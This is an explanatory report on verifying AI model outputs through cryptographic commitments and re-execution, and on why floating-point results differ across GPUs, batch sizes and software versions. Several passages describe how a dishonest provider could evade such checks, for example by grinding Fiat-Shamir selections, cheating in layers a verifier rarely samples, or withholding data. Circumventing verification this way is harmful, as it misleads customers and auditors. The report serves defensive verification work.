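# Verifying AI model outputs by commitment and re-execution, and the numerical differences between machines

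## What it means to verify a model's output by running it again

Verification by re-execution is a way to check that an AI model's output came from the model, input and settings that its provider names. The provider publishes a short value that ties the provider to the job and its result. Someone else later reruns the job and compares the two results. The method applies to text, pictures, sound, video and the lists of numbers that some models return instead.

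A customer who pays for a picture from a named image model can't easily tell whether that model made it, because different models give similar pictures for ordinary prompts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, give the hypothetical example of a service that advertises DALL-E 3 but secretly serves Stable Diffusion v1.4, which is cheaper to run.

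The crudest way for a provider to save money is to swap in a cheaper model. It can also keep the promised model but quantize it, which means storing or computing with fewer bits per number, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. Or it can run fewer steps. Most current image models start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, so a provider that promises 50 steps and runs 20 skips more than half of that work. A customer who gets a slightly soft picture can't tell whether the cause was a cheaper model, a quantized copy, a short run or bad luck.

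Statistical tests help a little if the customer can collect many outputs. Zhao and colleagues look for prompts on the border between two concepts, such as a corgi and a bagel, where the genuine model's outputs vary between the two and other models' outputs mostly don't. For text, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes pairs of services that sold the same model at different declared precision. A test based only on the text scored 1.00 at telling one pair apart and 0.67 for another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paired services belonged to different companies, so differences other than precision may have affected the scores. Honest providers also vary a good deal. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that two earlier tests, once calibrated to tolerate that variation, had no power to detect a provider that swapped the model in 10% of cases, at least on short responses and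 with 200 requests.

All of these tests evaluate a service as a whole. Re-execution addresses whether the model the customer paid for made this particular picture, which these tests can't determine.

### The parties and the five steps

The provider runs the model and claims that an output came from it, and the verifier checks the claim by running the model again. The verifier may be the customer, an auditor, an engineer at the provider or an inspector from another country. The verifier needs the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the input and the settings. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer of a closed commercial model never has the weights, so re-execution suits models with public weights or verifiers to whom the provider gives access. The main alternatives are trusted hardware, where a chip signs a statement of what it ran, and cryptographic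 proofs, where the provider computes a mathematical proof that the output follows from a committed model.

The provider first generates the picture and commits to a record of the model version, precision, prompt, number of steps and seed. The seed is the number from which a pseudorandom generator derives all the random values an image model needs, mainly for the starting noise. A re-run needs the same seed to reproduce that noise, because a different seed would give a different picture for the same prompt and make the check useless.

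The provider then puts the record and the picture through a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any size into a short digest of fixed length. If one pixel changes, the digest changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest under a sound hash function. Once the provider has published the digest, it can't substitute another picture or seed without creating a detectable mismatch. A commitment is a published value that binds its author to the data in this way, without necessarily revealing the data.

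Next, the verifier selects which jobs to check. Re-running everything would roughly double the computing bill, so the usual plan is a random sample, drawn after the provider has committed and can no longer tidy up the jobs in question. If a fraction *p* of the outputs is wrong, and every check of a wrong output exposes it, then *n* checks expose at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calculates how likely a given number of checks is to find a wrong output. If 1% of outputs are wrong, 100 checks have a 63.4% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95.1% chance. If 0.1% are wrong, it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. These probabilities don't depend on the total number of jobs, so a huge provider needs no larger sample than a small one. They do assume that every check works, which is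 generous because the last two steps can fail.

An alternative to random sampling is to treat a committed output as final unless somebody challenges it within a set period. Yao, Su and colleagues built such a system, described in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025), and tested it on four models, including the image model Stable Diffusion v1-5, and on four types of GPU, the processors that run most AI models. This approach takes very little computation when nobody challenges an output, but it depends on somebody checking.

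The provider then hands over the record for each selected job, and the verifier hashes it. If data is missing or the digest doesn't match the published one, the provider fails the check and the verifier doesn't need to run anything. Otherwise, the verifier loads the same weights, sets the same seed and settings, and generates the picture again. For verifiers who don't trust their own re-run machine, Cankaya suggests giving it the inputs but withholding the provider's output, because a compromised machine that had that output could simply return it.

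In the fourth step, the verifier measures how far apart the two results are, using a metric both sides agreed on beforehand. Comparing digests usually fails because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, and even a difference in the last decimal place changes the digest completely.

What the verifier measures depends on the kind of output. Some models return an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a text, image or sound, and the verifier can compute the distance between two embeddings directly. Many image, audio and video models work internally on a latent, a compressed array that a decoder turns into pixels or sound. For these models, the verifier could compare either the latents or the finished files, and a discrepancy may seem more serious in one comparison than in the other.

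Last, the verifier accepts the output if the distance is no larger than a tolerance, which both sides have also fixed in advance. It may still reject a correct output (a false rejection), for instance because the provider's GPU rounds differently from the verifier's, or accept an incorrect one (a false acceptance). For a given metric, a wider tolerance means fewer false rejections but more room for false acceptances. If the output of a lightly quantized model is no further from the re-run than the output of the correct model on a different make of machine, no tolerance on that metric will separate them. Much of the technical work on re-execution addresses this problem.

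### What a match establishes

A match supports only the claim that the committed output is consistent, within the tolerance, with this model, input and settings. It doesn't show which machine produced the output, or when. A provider could have stored the picture from an earlier run with the same prompt and seed.

A provider can also pass a consistency check with text the model did not generate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) discusses schemes in which the provider sends a compressed sample of the model's internal numbers with the text, and the verifier recomputes them from the finished text. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and pass with a perfect score because the internal numbers would be genuine. Fixing the seed in advance removes most of that freedom, since the verifier can then work out what the model should have produced.

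A match is not evidence that the output is true, good or safe. If a model draws hands with six fingers, the re-run will reproduce them, and the verifier will correctly accept the picture. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment is not evidence of quality, and that a good score on a quality measure doesn't show which model ran. A customer who cares about both therefore has to check them separately.

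### Who would use such checks

People found the best-documented failures through looser comparisons than the five steps, without commitments. These failures are still the best evidence that model outputs need checking.

Customers have the most obvious reason to check a model's output, because a seller may not be running the model they paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints, each a model sold by one of three resellers. To check whether each endpoint ran the advertised model, they sent it crafted questions and compared the style of its answers with that of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5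 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed fingerprint supports the suspicion of a swapped model but doesn't prove it or show intent. They couldn't settle the matter by re-running the models, because the models were closed. A customer can re-run a model whose weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues did this on a small scale with Llama 3.1 8B. They sent requests to companies serving the model, with the randomness turned off, and replayed the answers on a copy they trusted.

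Providers can use the same comparison to find their own mistakes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other companies sell access to them. After complaints about uneven quality, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each vendor and compared the responses with its own service's. One score measured how closely a vendor's copy matched the official model on when to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. Another measured how many of those calls were in a valid format.

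Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists vendors' scores by name. In its November 2025 results for one version of the model, Nebius scored 50.60% on the first measure and Groq scored 69.52%, although all of Groq's calls were well formed. These scores are less bad than they look, because Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% in repeated tests. The company therefore set the passing mark at 80%. In this report's terms, it measured the honest spread (how far apart correct runs lie) and set the tolerance just outside it.

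Most of the discrepancies can be explained without dishonesty. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a successor to the test, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong settings for how the model picks its words. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes debugging the original test's results on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. That work led to advice to use newer chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the exact text a model reads.

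Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025 that was harder to find. In late August the company changed the code that picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) in its Claude models. The change exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens on Google's TPU chips. For some batch sizes and model configurations the shortcut returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be excluded. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Two other bugs in the same weeks made user reports harder to interpret. A small piece of test code showed the fault clearly by giving wrong answers on the TPU and right ones on an ordinary processor, which is a small-scale form of re-execution. It is uncertain whether routine re-runs would have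 caught the fault sooner, but Karvonen and colleagues got encouraging results with a simulated bug of a related kind. They made a sampler ignore the model's preferences 1% of the time, and for Llama 3.1 8B their comparison detected this from a modest number of tokens.

The third use, checks between states, has only been proposed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how governments might confirm that a rival keeps to agreed rules, such as a rule that developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities before deploying them widely. They list partial re-execution among the mechanisms for verifying that declared models and their outputs came about as claimed. Re-running declared work can't by itself show that nobody is running large jobs in secret, so they suggest combining it with measurements such as a data centre's power use, to see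 whether the declared work adds up to the total. They also warn that much of the technology has yet to be built, and that a rule can be fully verifiable and still fail to address the danger it was written for.

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, has drafted a fuller design. Devices on the network cables of a data centre would hash all the traffic going in and out, and only the hashes would leave the building. When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the provider would send the underlying data into a sealed room on its own premises. At least three separate sets of machines there would each re-run the job, with one set trusted by each side and one by a third party. No verdict would be released until they agreed.

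A mismatch in such a system could mean that the provider lied about the job or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation, and expects deterrence to weaken if a cheat can explain away every mismatch as a malfunction. In the draft, Cankaya therefore calls for testing beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, for deciding whether a mismatch was due to error or malice. The draft does not specify what that procedure would involve.

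## What the provider commits to, and when

A mismatch counts against a provider only if the provider can't change its account of the job afterwards. If the commitment leaves out the number of steps, a provider that ran 20 can claim that 20 were agreed, and the verifier's re-run will match. The commitment therefore has to specify everything that affects the picture or the verdict.

### The record for one image

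The table sets out a record for an invented job, a picture of a lighthouse from an image model with public weights.

| Field | Example | What a provider could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Digest of the weight files | Run a cheaper model and later say it meant that one |
| Precision | 16-bit floating point | Quantize the model to 4 bits |
| Prompt | The customer's words plus any text the provider adds | Add hidden instructions, or claim that another prompt produced the picture |
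| Seed | 81724, with the name of the random generator | Say the seed is lost, so that no re-run can match |
| Generation settings | 50 steps, sampling method, picture size | Run 20 steps |
| Software and hardware | Library versions, type of GPU | Blame a mismatch on a machine it never used |
| Output | Digest of the pixels | Swap in a proper picture once the customer complains |
| Metric | Average difference per pixel | Choose the measure on which its picture looks closest |
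| Tolerance | 2 brightness levels out of 255 | Widen the limit until the picture passes |
| Retention | 90 days from publication | Delete the data and say the time was up |

The weights need a digest because the model behind a name can change. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, recorded the exact name of a Claude model for later re-runs, but warned that the company could change the weights under that name. The provider doesn't have to send the digest with every job. In FlashProve-Next, Song has the provider commit once to the weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts, the key for random sampling and the rounding error each operation may make.

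Settings that are easy to overlook also cause trouble. In one of Alimoğlu's early tests, two honestly generated answers to the same question were 0.95 apart, about as far apart as answers to unrelated questions, because the program had picked up the configuration of the machine it ran on. Part of the fix was to record the full system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message).

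A provider that picks the seed itself can sell one stored picture to every customer who sends the same prompt, and every re-run will match. Customers can prevent this by supplying a random number that goes into the seed. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, includes a 256-bit random number from the client in each statement the provider has to prove.

### Turning the record into bytes

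A hash function works on a string of bytes, and the same picture or number can be encoded as many different strings. The number 1.0 as a 32-bit floating-point value is 3F 80 00 00 in hexadecimal if the most significant byte comes first, and 00 00 80 3F if it comes last. As a 16-bit value it is 3C 00. If an honest provider and an honest verifier use different encodings, they will get different digests for identical results.

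Two programs can save the same pixels as PNG files with different bytes, because they compress the data differently or write different metadata. The agreement must therefore specify whether the digest covers the file or the raw array. For the array, it must also specify the number type, the byte order and the order of rows, columns and colours. It makes sense to commit to both the array, for the comparison, and the file, so that the customer can check it against what arrived.

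The rest of the record needs the same care. If a provider joins the fields together without separators, "2817" could mean 28 steps with seed 17 or 2 steps with seed 817. *Vaara Receipt* (2026), a draft specification for receipts, avoids such problems by computing every digest over a standard form of JSON, a common text format for structured data. This form fixes the field order and number format. Another draft, *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), also fixes the list of top-level fields and requires verifiers to reject a receipt with any unknown field.

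The strictness is necessary because comparing two hashes doesn't show how much their inputs differ. SHA-256, the function that most of these schemes use, processes its input in 64-byte blocks, mixing each block over 64 rounds and carrying the result into the next. One flipped bit affects the whole internal state within a few rounds, after which each of the 256 output bits has about an even chance of changing. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by one bit in the usual encoding, but their digests begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03.

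By comparing two digests, a verifier can tell whether two byte strings are equal, but not how much they differ. The digest establishes which picture the provider claimed, but the verifier needs the picture itself to measure how close it is to the re-run.

### A working example: Gensyn's receipts

The company Gensyn distributes REE (Reproducible Execution Environment), a program that runs language models and writes a receipt for each run. According to Gensyn's *Receipts*, the final hash covers the exact model revision on Hugging Face (a site that hosts models), the task configuration, the prompt, the definitions of any tools the model could call, the sampling parameters and the tokens the model produced. REE uses special operators meant to give bit-identical results on all supported hardware, so outputs must match exactly and the receipt includes no metric or tolerance for comparing them.

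The receipt also names the type of GPU, but the hash doesn't cover that entry, so anyone can edit it without invalidating the receipt. This does little harm if the hardware doesn't affect the output. In a system that allows a tolerance, a provider could wait until it saw a mismatch and then name a type of GPU that would explain it.

REE offers two checks. "Validate" recomputes the hashes from the data in the receipt, and "verify" runs the whole job again. Validation only shows that the receipt is consistent with itself. Someone could invent an answer, hash it correctly and get a receipt that validates. Gensyn's page explains this limit, but its opening wrongly promises that anyone can check a result against its inputs without re-running it. *Introducing REE* calls independent re-execution the point of the system.

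Verification depends on the software version. In version 0.6.0, Gensyn changed one kernel (a program that performs one operation on a GPU), which altered the exact bits of its output. Version 0.7.0 added a library that splits some prompts into tokens differently. As a result, an older receipt can pass validation but fail verification on version 0.8.0 even though nobody cheated. Gensyn advises users to verify old receipts with the version that made them. The receipt records that version, but the list of hashed fields doesn't include it.

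### Opening one value from a Merkle tree

A single digest over a large record is all or nothing: to check any part of it, the verifier needs every byte. A Merkle tree lets the provider reveal one item and prove that it belongs to the commitment. Say the provider of the lighthouse picture saves the latent after steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. With these as x1 to x4, H as the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings, the tree is:

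```
h1 = H(x1)     h2 = H(x2)     h3 = H(x3)     h4 = H(x4)
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)              h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

The provider publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for the latent after step 30, the provider sends x3 together with h4 and h12. The verifier hashes x3 to get h3, hashes h3 joined with h4 to get h34, and then hashes h12 joined with h34. If the result equals the published root, x3 is the value the provider committed to. The root also depends on the order of the hashes, so the provider can't pass off the latent from step 20 as the one from step 30.

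The other three latents stay private because nobody knows how to reverse the digests h4 and h12. Hashing doesn't hide values that are easy to guess, though. Anyone can hash "50 steps" and compare the result with the digest, so a provider that wants to hide a short field has to add random bytes to it before hashing.

The proof grows by one hash each time the number of items doubles. A provider could put the records of a million jobs into one tree, publish the root at the end of the day, and prove that any one record is in it with 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. Customers should check that their own jobs are in the tree, because checking a sample of the committed jobs can't reveal jobs that the provider left out.

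### The order of events

The metric and tolerance must be fixed before the output exists. Otherwise, a provider that already holds a picture from a 4-bit model could run the proper model once, measure the distance between the two pictures and propose a tolerance just above it. Even if the provider's software fixes the terms first, outsiders can't confirm this in Alimoğlu's protocol, because the public ledger receives the metric and tolerance only together with the output's digest. Alimoğlu suggests that the requester or the system handing out the jobs could sign the terms in advance, but doesn't define such a step.

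The provider has to commit to the output no later than delivery. Otherwise it could send the customer a picture made with less computation, then do a proper run later for the record. *Seal, Then Sample* makes the related point that a cryptographic proof of a replayed job is not evidence that the original run took place. Customers can check that the record matches what they received by hashing their own copy and comparing the hash with the commitment.

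The verifier randomly draws the jobs to check only after the commitment is public. The detection formula from the previous section follows from this draw. If a share *f* of the jobs is bad, each draw is good with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent draws are all good with probability (1 − *f*)^*n* and include at least one bad job with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For small *f*, a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad job takes about 3/*f* checks, so 300 are enough when 1% of the jobs are bad.

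The formula assumes that the verifier may draw the same job twice. Drawing without repeats does slightly better. With 10 bad jobs among 1,000, checking 300 different jobs finds at least one bad job with probability 97.2%. If the comparison exposes a bad output only half the time, *f* effectively halves, so 300 checks reach only 78%, and it takes about 600 to get back to 95%. If a provider cheats on one job in a million, 300 checks will catch it about 0.03% of the time. Random checks therefore work against a provider that cuts costs on many jobs, but they offer almost no protection to a customer if someone tampers with just one picture.

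The draw needs a source of randomness that the provider can't influence. The simplest is a number that the verifier announces after the commitment. Song instead uses the Fiat–Shamir method, which computes the selection from a hash of the commitment, so no verifier has to be online. But the provider can then see the selection before publishing anything. If the selection would expose cheating, the provider can change something trivial in the record and hash again. At a detection probability of 95%, it would need about 20 attempts on average to escape detection, so this method needs a far higher probability per attempt than one with a live verifier.

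### Committing to intermediate values

If the provider has committed only to the finished picture, the verifier has to repeat the whole job, and a mismatch doesn't show where the two runs diverged. With the four latents in the tree above, the verifier can open those from steps 20 and 30, run ten steps from the first, and compare the result with the second, which takes a fifth of the work. Because the check starts from the provider's own numbers, rounding differences also accumulate over only ten steps. Song goes much further, checking single blocks of the computation from committed inputs, so the permitted error stays at the scale of one operation.

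The provider has to store the intermediate latents, and one check is less likely to catch tampering confined to a few steps. In Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image model, the latent for a 1,024 by 1,024 picture has 128 × 128 × 4 numbers. At two bytes per number, four latents take about 0.5 MB and all fifty about 6.6 MB, compared with 3.1 MB for the raw picture. If the provider tampers with only one of the five ten-step stretches, a check of one random stretch misses it four times out of five.

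In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that checks individual neurons. A trusted party first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After each run, the provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to the trace, meaning the activations (values) of all the neurons. The verifier then sends a random number that selects one neuron in the output layer. The provider opens that neuron, all the neurons that feed into it and the weights between them, and the verifier recomputes its value. The next neuron is chosen at random from those that fed into it, and the check repeats back to the input.

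The check covers a whole path because single random neurons turned out to be poor evidence. The base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 hardly differed in the early layers and clearly differed in the last ones, so checking a single neuron near the input would often pass the wrong model.

For Llama 2 7B, the scheme took 5.8 milliseconds to commit and 12.44 milliseconds to verify, and required sending about 3.4 MB of data. zkLLM, which proves every step cryptographically, took 388 seconds to produce its proof on the same machine. Attempts to forge a trace for the chat model never came close to the genuine activations in about 3.5 million tested paths.

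These results cover a provider that runs another model or forges a trace by the methods the team tried, but not one that changes the computation as little as possible. Anchuri and colleagues show that if the provider changes a single neuron in a layer of *N*, checking one path detects the change with probability at most 1/*N*. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the formula above gives about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection. Their check also requires exact equality, but machines running the model correctly often don't produce identical values. The researchers acknowledge that a very strict threshold may reject correct runs. The provider also has to reveal the opened activations and weights, which a company with a secret model may refuse to do.

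Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, build the tolerance in. Their provider commits to the activations of each layer through a polynomial that passes through all of them, which keeps the proofs short. Once the provider has published the root, the verifier picks some layers, asks for entries in them and recomputes those entries from the committed inputs. If the verifier picks a faulty layer with probability *p*, a share *ρ* of its entries is wrong by more than the tolerance, and the verifier checks *k* entries, then the chance of detection is at least

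*p* [1 − (1 − *ρ*)^*k*],

leaving aside the negligible chance that somebody breaks the cryptography. With *p* = 50%, *ρ* = 1% and *k* = 300, this comes to about 48%. Checking more entries can't lift it above 50%, because half the time the verifier is looking at the wrong layer.

The main question is therefore how to choose the layers. Baser and colleagues rank them by how strongly a disturbance is likely to affect the output. A provider that knows the ranking can cheat in the layers ranked too low to be chosen, so they sometimes choose layers at random instead. They tested this against an attacker who knew the policy. When the verifier always used the ranking, every attack escaped detection, but only 4% changed the output. With purely random choices, 20% of attacks escaped, and 11% of all attacks both escaped and changed the output. A customer who only cares about the answer would therefore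 prefer the ranking, while one who wants to know whether the provider did the work it charged for would prefer random choices.

For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 run of about ten seconds, the method added 98.6 milliseconds for the provider and 12 for the verifier, and it detected 96% of the attacks in the main comparison. It depends on a one-time setup with secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge openings. The reported speed-up of up to 1,416 times over Merkle trees is for trees with 64 branches at every node, where a proof for 16.8 million items contains 252 hashes, compared with only 24 in an ordinary two-branch tree.

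Verifiers can also commit to intermediate values. In *VeriLLM* (2025), which splits a language model across many machines, each verifier recomputes the intermediate values of its own layers and puts a signed Merkle root of these values on a public blockchain, so it can't revise its finding later without being detected.

### Missing data and conflicting commitments

If a provider doesn't hand over the data for a job selected for checking, that must count as a failed check. Otherwise, a cheating provider will withhold the data for every bad job selected, and the detection probability drops to zero.

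Alimoğlu gives missing data its own verdict, UNAVAILABLE, with the same consequence as a mismatch. It applies if the provider doesn't supply the input, the output, the context of the run or the agreed terms in time. The time limit runs from when the commitment appears on the ledger, because a commitment signed during a long network outage might otherwise expire before anyone could see it. The verdict doesn't establish who was at fault, since a refusal, a broken connection and a mistake by the verifier all look the same from outside. Depositing an encrypted copy with a third party at the time of the commitment would settle many such cases. For raw pictures of the size above, this would take about 3.1 terabytes of storage per million jobs.

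A provider could also publish two commitments for one job, one to the low-compute picture and one to a proper one, and open whichever suits it. Alimoğlu's ledger accepts only one commitment per provider for each job identifier, and each new commitment must reference the previous one. But the provider computes the identifier itself, so it can register the same run under two descriptions. Having the customer sign the identifier would prevent this.

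It is harder to catch a provider that signs two different continuations of its chain while offline and later publishes only one. Alimoğlu tried this, and the ledger did not detect it, because the only evidence was the unpublished branch. The proposed remedy is to have witnesses countersign the latest commitment and compare what they have seen, which works if at least one of them is honest and reachable.

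## Why the same model gives different numbers on different hardware

Correct runs of the same model differ because computers round nearly every result, and two machines that add the same numbers in different orders round at different points. How much the runs differ depends on the chip, the software and the number of other requests the machine is handling.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

AI models compute mainly with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed count of significant bits, so the gap between neighbouring values widens as the values grow. Three formats are common:

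| Format | Significant bits | Gap between neighbours just above 256 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 24 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 11 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 8 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

BF16, short for bfloat16, is a common choice for running language models. It covers about the same range as FP32 in half the space, but with much less precision. Between 256 and 512 it contains only even numbers, so 257 doesn't exist in BF16. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties chooses the neighbour whose last bit is 0, here 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on where the machine starts:

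```
(256 + 1) + 1:    256 + 1 → 256    256 + 1 → 256
256 + (1 + 1):    1 + 1 = 2        256 + 2 = 258
```

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order in which a machine adds up a long sum, called the reduction order, affects the result. Using more bits makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. In the 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true sum was zero, but even 64-bit arithmetic gave 102 different results.

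GPUs seldom add in BF16. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions of the main kernels on an NVIDIA A100. Most take 16-bit inputs, add in FP32, and round to 16 bits only when they store the result for the next kernel. In almost all the important kernels, this last rounding causes far more error than the arithmetic before it.

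The reduction order still matters because the final rounding to BF16 can magnify a tiny difference. For example, two orders might give the FP32 sums 256.99997 and 257.00003, which are two FP32 steps apart. These round to 256 and 258 in BF16, so the difference grows more than 30,000-fold. Most pairs of sums don't fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so both round to the same BF16 value and the difference disappears.

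### What changes from one machine to another

| Source | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Tensor cores | How many products the chip adds at once, and which bits it drops |
| Special functions | The last bits of exponentials, reciprocals and square roots |
| Kernel and tile size | How the software divides a long sum into parts |
| Batch size | Which kernel the library selects |
| Library version | The available kernels and the rules for selecting them |
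| Splitting across GPUs | Which parts of a sum each GPU adds |
| Number format | How coarsely the machine rounds |

**Tensor cores** are the units on NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply matrices, which is most of the work in running a model. Software can't change how they add. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out their behaviour by testing them with chosen inputs, then compared a software model with the chips on millions of random inputs. For 16-bit inputs, the V100 adds 4 products at a time to the running total, the A100 and L40S add 8, and the H100 and B200 add 16. The core lines up the products and the running total with the largest of them and cuts off the bits that don't fit. The A100 keeps 24 bits after the binary point and the H100 keeps 25.

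That one bit can change the result. Suppose the running total is 1 and the next sixteen products are each 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. Going by Khattak and Mikaitis's description, the A100 would cut off all of them and return 1, while the H100 would keep them and return about 1.0000005. AMD's equivalent units align, add and round differently from NVIDIA's, according to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026).

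The usual floating-point standard requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic but lets manufacturers approximate **special functions** such as exponentials, so the last bits of their results can differ between machines. NVIDIA's chips look these functions up in built-in tables that vary by architecture. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the results repeat exactly but can be off by up to two units in the last place. The results for sines and cosines, which many language models use to encode word positions, depend on the software library instead.

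**Kernels** determine the order of every sum too long for one tensor-core instruction. A matrix-multiplication kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores. A 1,024-by-1,024 output divided into 128-by-128 tiles has 64 tiles, but an A100 has 108 cores and an H100 has 132. To use the idle cores, the software may split each sum across several cores and then combine the partial sums. This changes how the additions are grouped, as in the example above, from (256 + 1) + 1 to 256 + (1 + 1).

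The fastest kernel settings differ between GPUs, so the software often selects different settings on each. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search selected the same settings on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on one GPU changed the selection for 1 of the 9 shapes, because the measured times of similarly fast settings fluctuate.

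They also ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications through cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. None gave identical bits on all three GPUs, and the A100 and L40S results differed on all seven. Where two GPUs' results differed, 88–99% of the output values were different, though by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. When all three GPUs used the same kernel and order of operations, their results were identical for all seven multiplications.

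**Batch size** is the number of requests a server processes together. It changes the shape of the matrices, which determines the kernel the library selects. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The test used very large positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669.

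The effect of batch size depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. While it reads a prompt, the matrices have one row for every token of every request, so a long prompt already fills the GPU. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the output of this phase for prompts above about 4,000 tokens. While the model generates text, the matrices have only one row per request. Most changes in batch size altered the output of this phase in the tests, although some neighbouring sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the output.

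**Library versions** can matter a lot or not at all. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, gave identical results on the A100. Versions 11.8 and 12.1 gave hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) that differed by 1–5% of their length. Cankaya traces this to changes in the set of available kernels.

**Splitting a model across GPUs** changes the numbers only if it divides individual sums between them. Tensor parallelism does this, because several GPUs share each layer and the system combines their partial sums. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds whole layers and passes its results to the next. Cankaya got identical outputs from Mistral Small 3 on one A100 and with pipeline parallelism on two and four.

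**The number format** sets the size of every rounding error. Many programs run nominally FP32 multiplications on tensor cores in TF32 format, which first cuts the inputs to 11 significant bits. Cooper and colleagues point out that turning TF32 off in PyTorch, the most common framework, doesn't turn it off in kernels written in Triton, another popular tool. A commitment that lists only "FP32" therefore doesn't specify which arithmetic was used.

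Some differences that look numerical are caused by different inputs. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so the input changes at midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone made outputs differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts.

### Does the same run repeat itself?

A verifier needs to know whether a difference would go away under identical conditions. If it would, the provider can record those conditions for the verifier to match, but otherwise no record is complete enough to remove the difference.

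True randomness usually comes from atomic addition, in which many cores add their numbers to one shared total. The hardware ensures that every number is counted, but it doesn't fix the order. The order depends on which cores finish first, so the same program can give different results each time it runs on the same machine. For example, if three cores hold 256, 1 and 1 and the total is in BF16, the result is 256 when the 256 arrives first and 258 when it arrives last.

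A GPU can work in parallel and round throughout a calculation, yet give the same result every time. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, all the results were identical to the bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that model outputs vary because of how GPUs always work. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, attributes the order of a sum to how the GPU schedules its threads, the small units of work that run in parallel.

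The kernels a language model uses to produce text rarely need atomic additions, because there are often enough separate sums to give each core its own. When a kernel does split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with little slowdown. Parallel execution makes many reduction orders possible, but a fixed rule usually selects one.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in outputs to changes in batch size. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. The batch size determines which kernels run, and the kernels determine the order in which numbers are added. The same set of requests would give the same results, but a customer can't see the other requests, so the output looks random.

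The main evidence is an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

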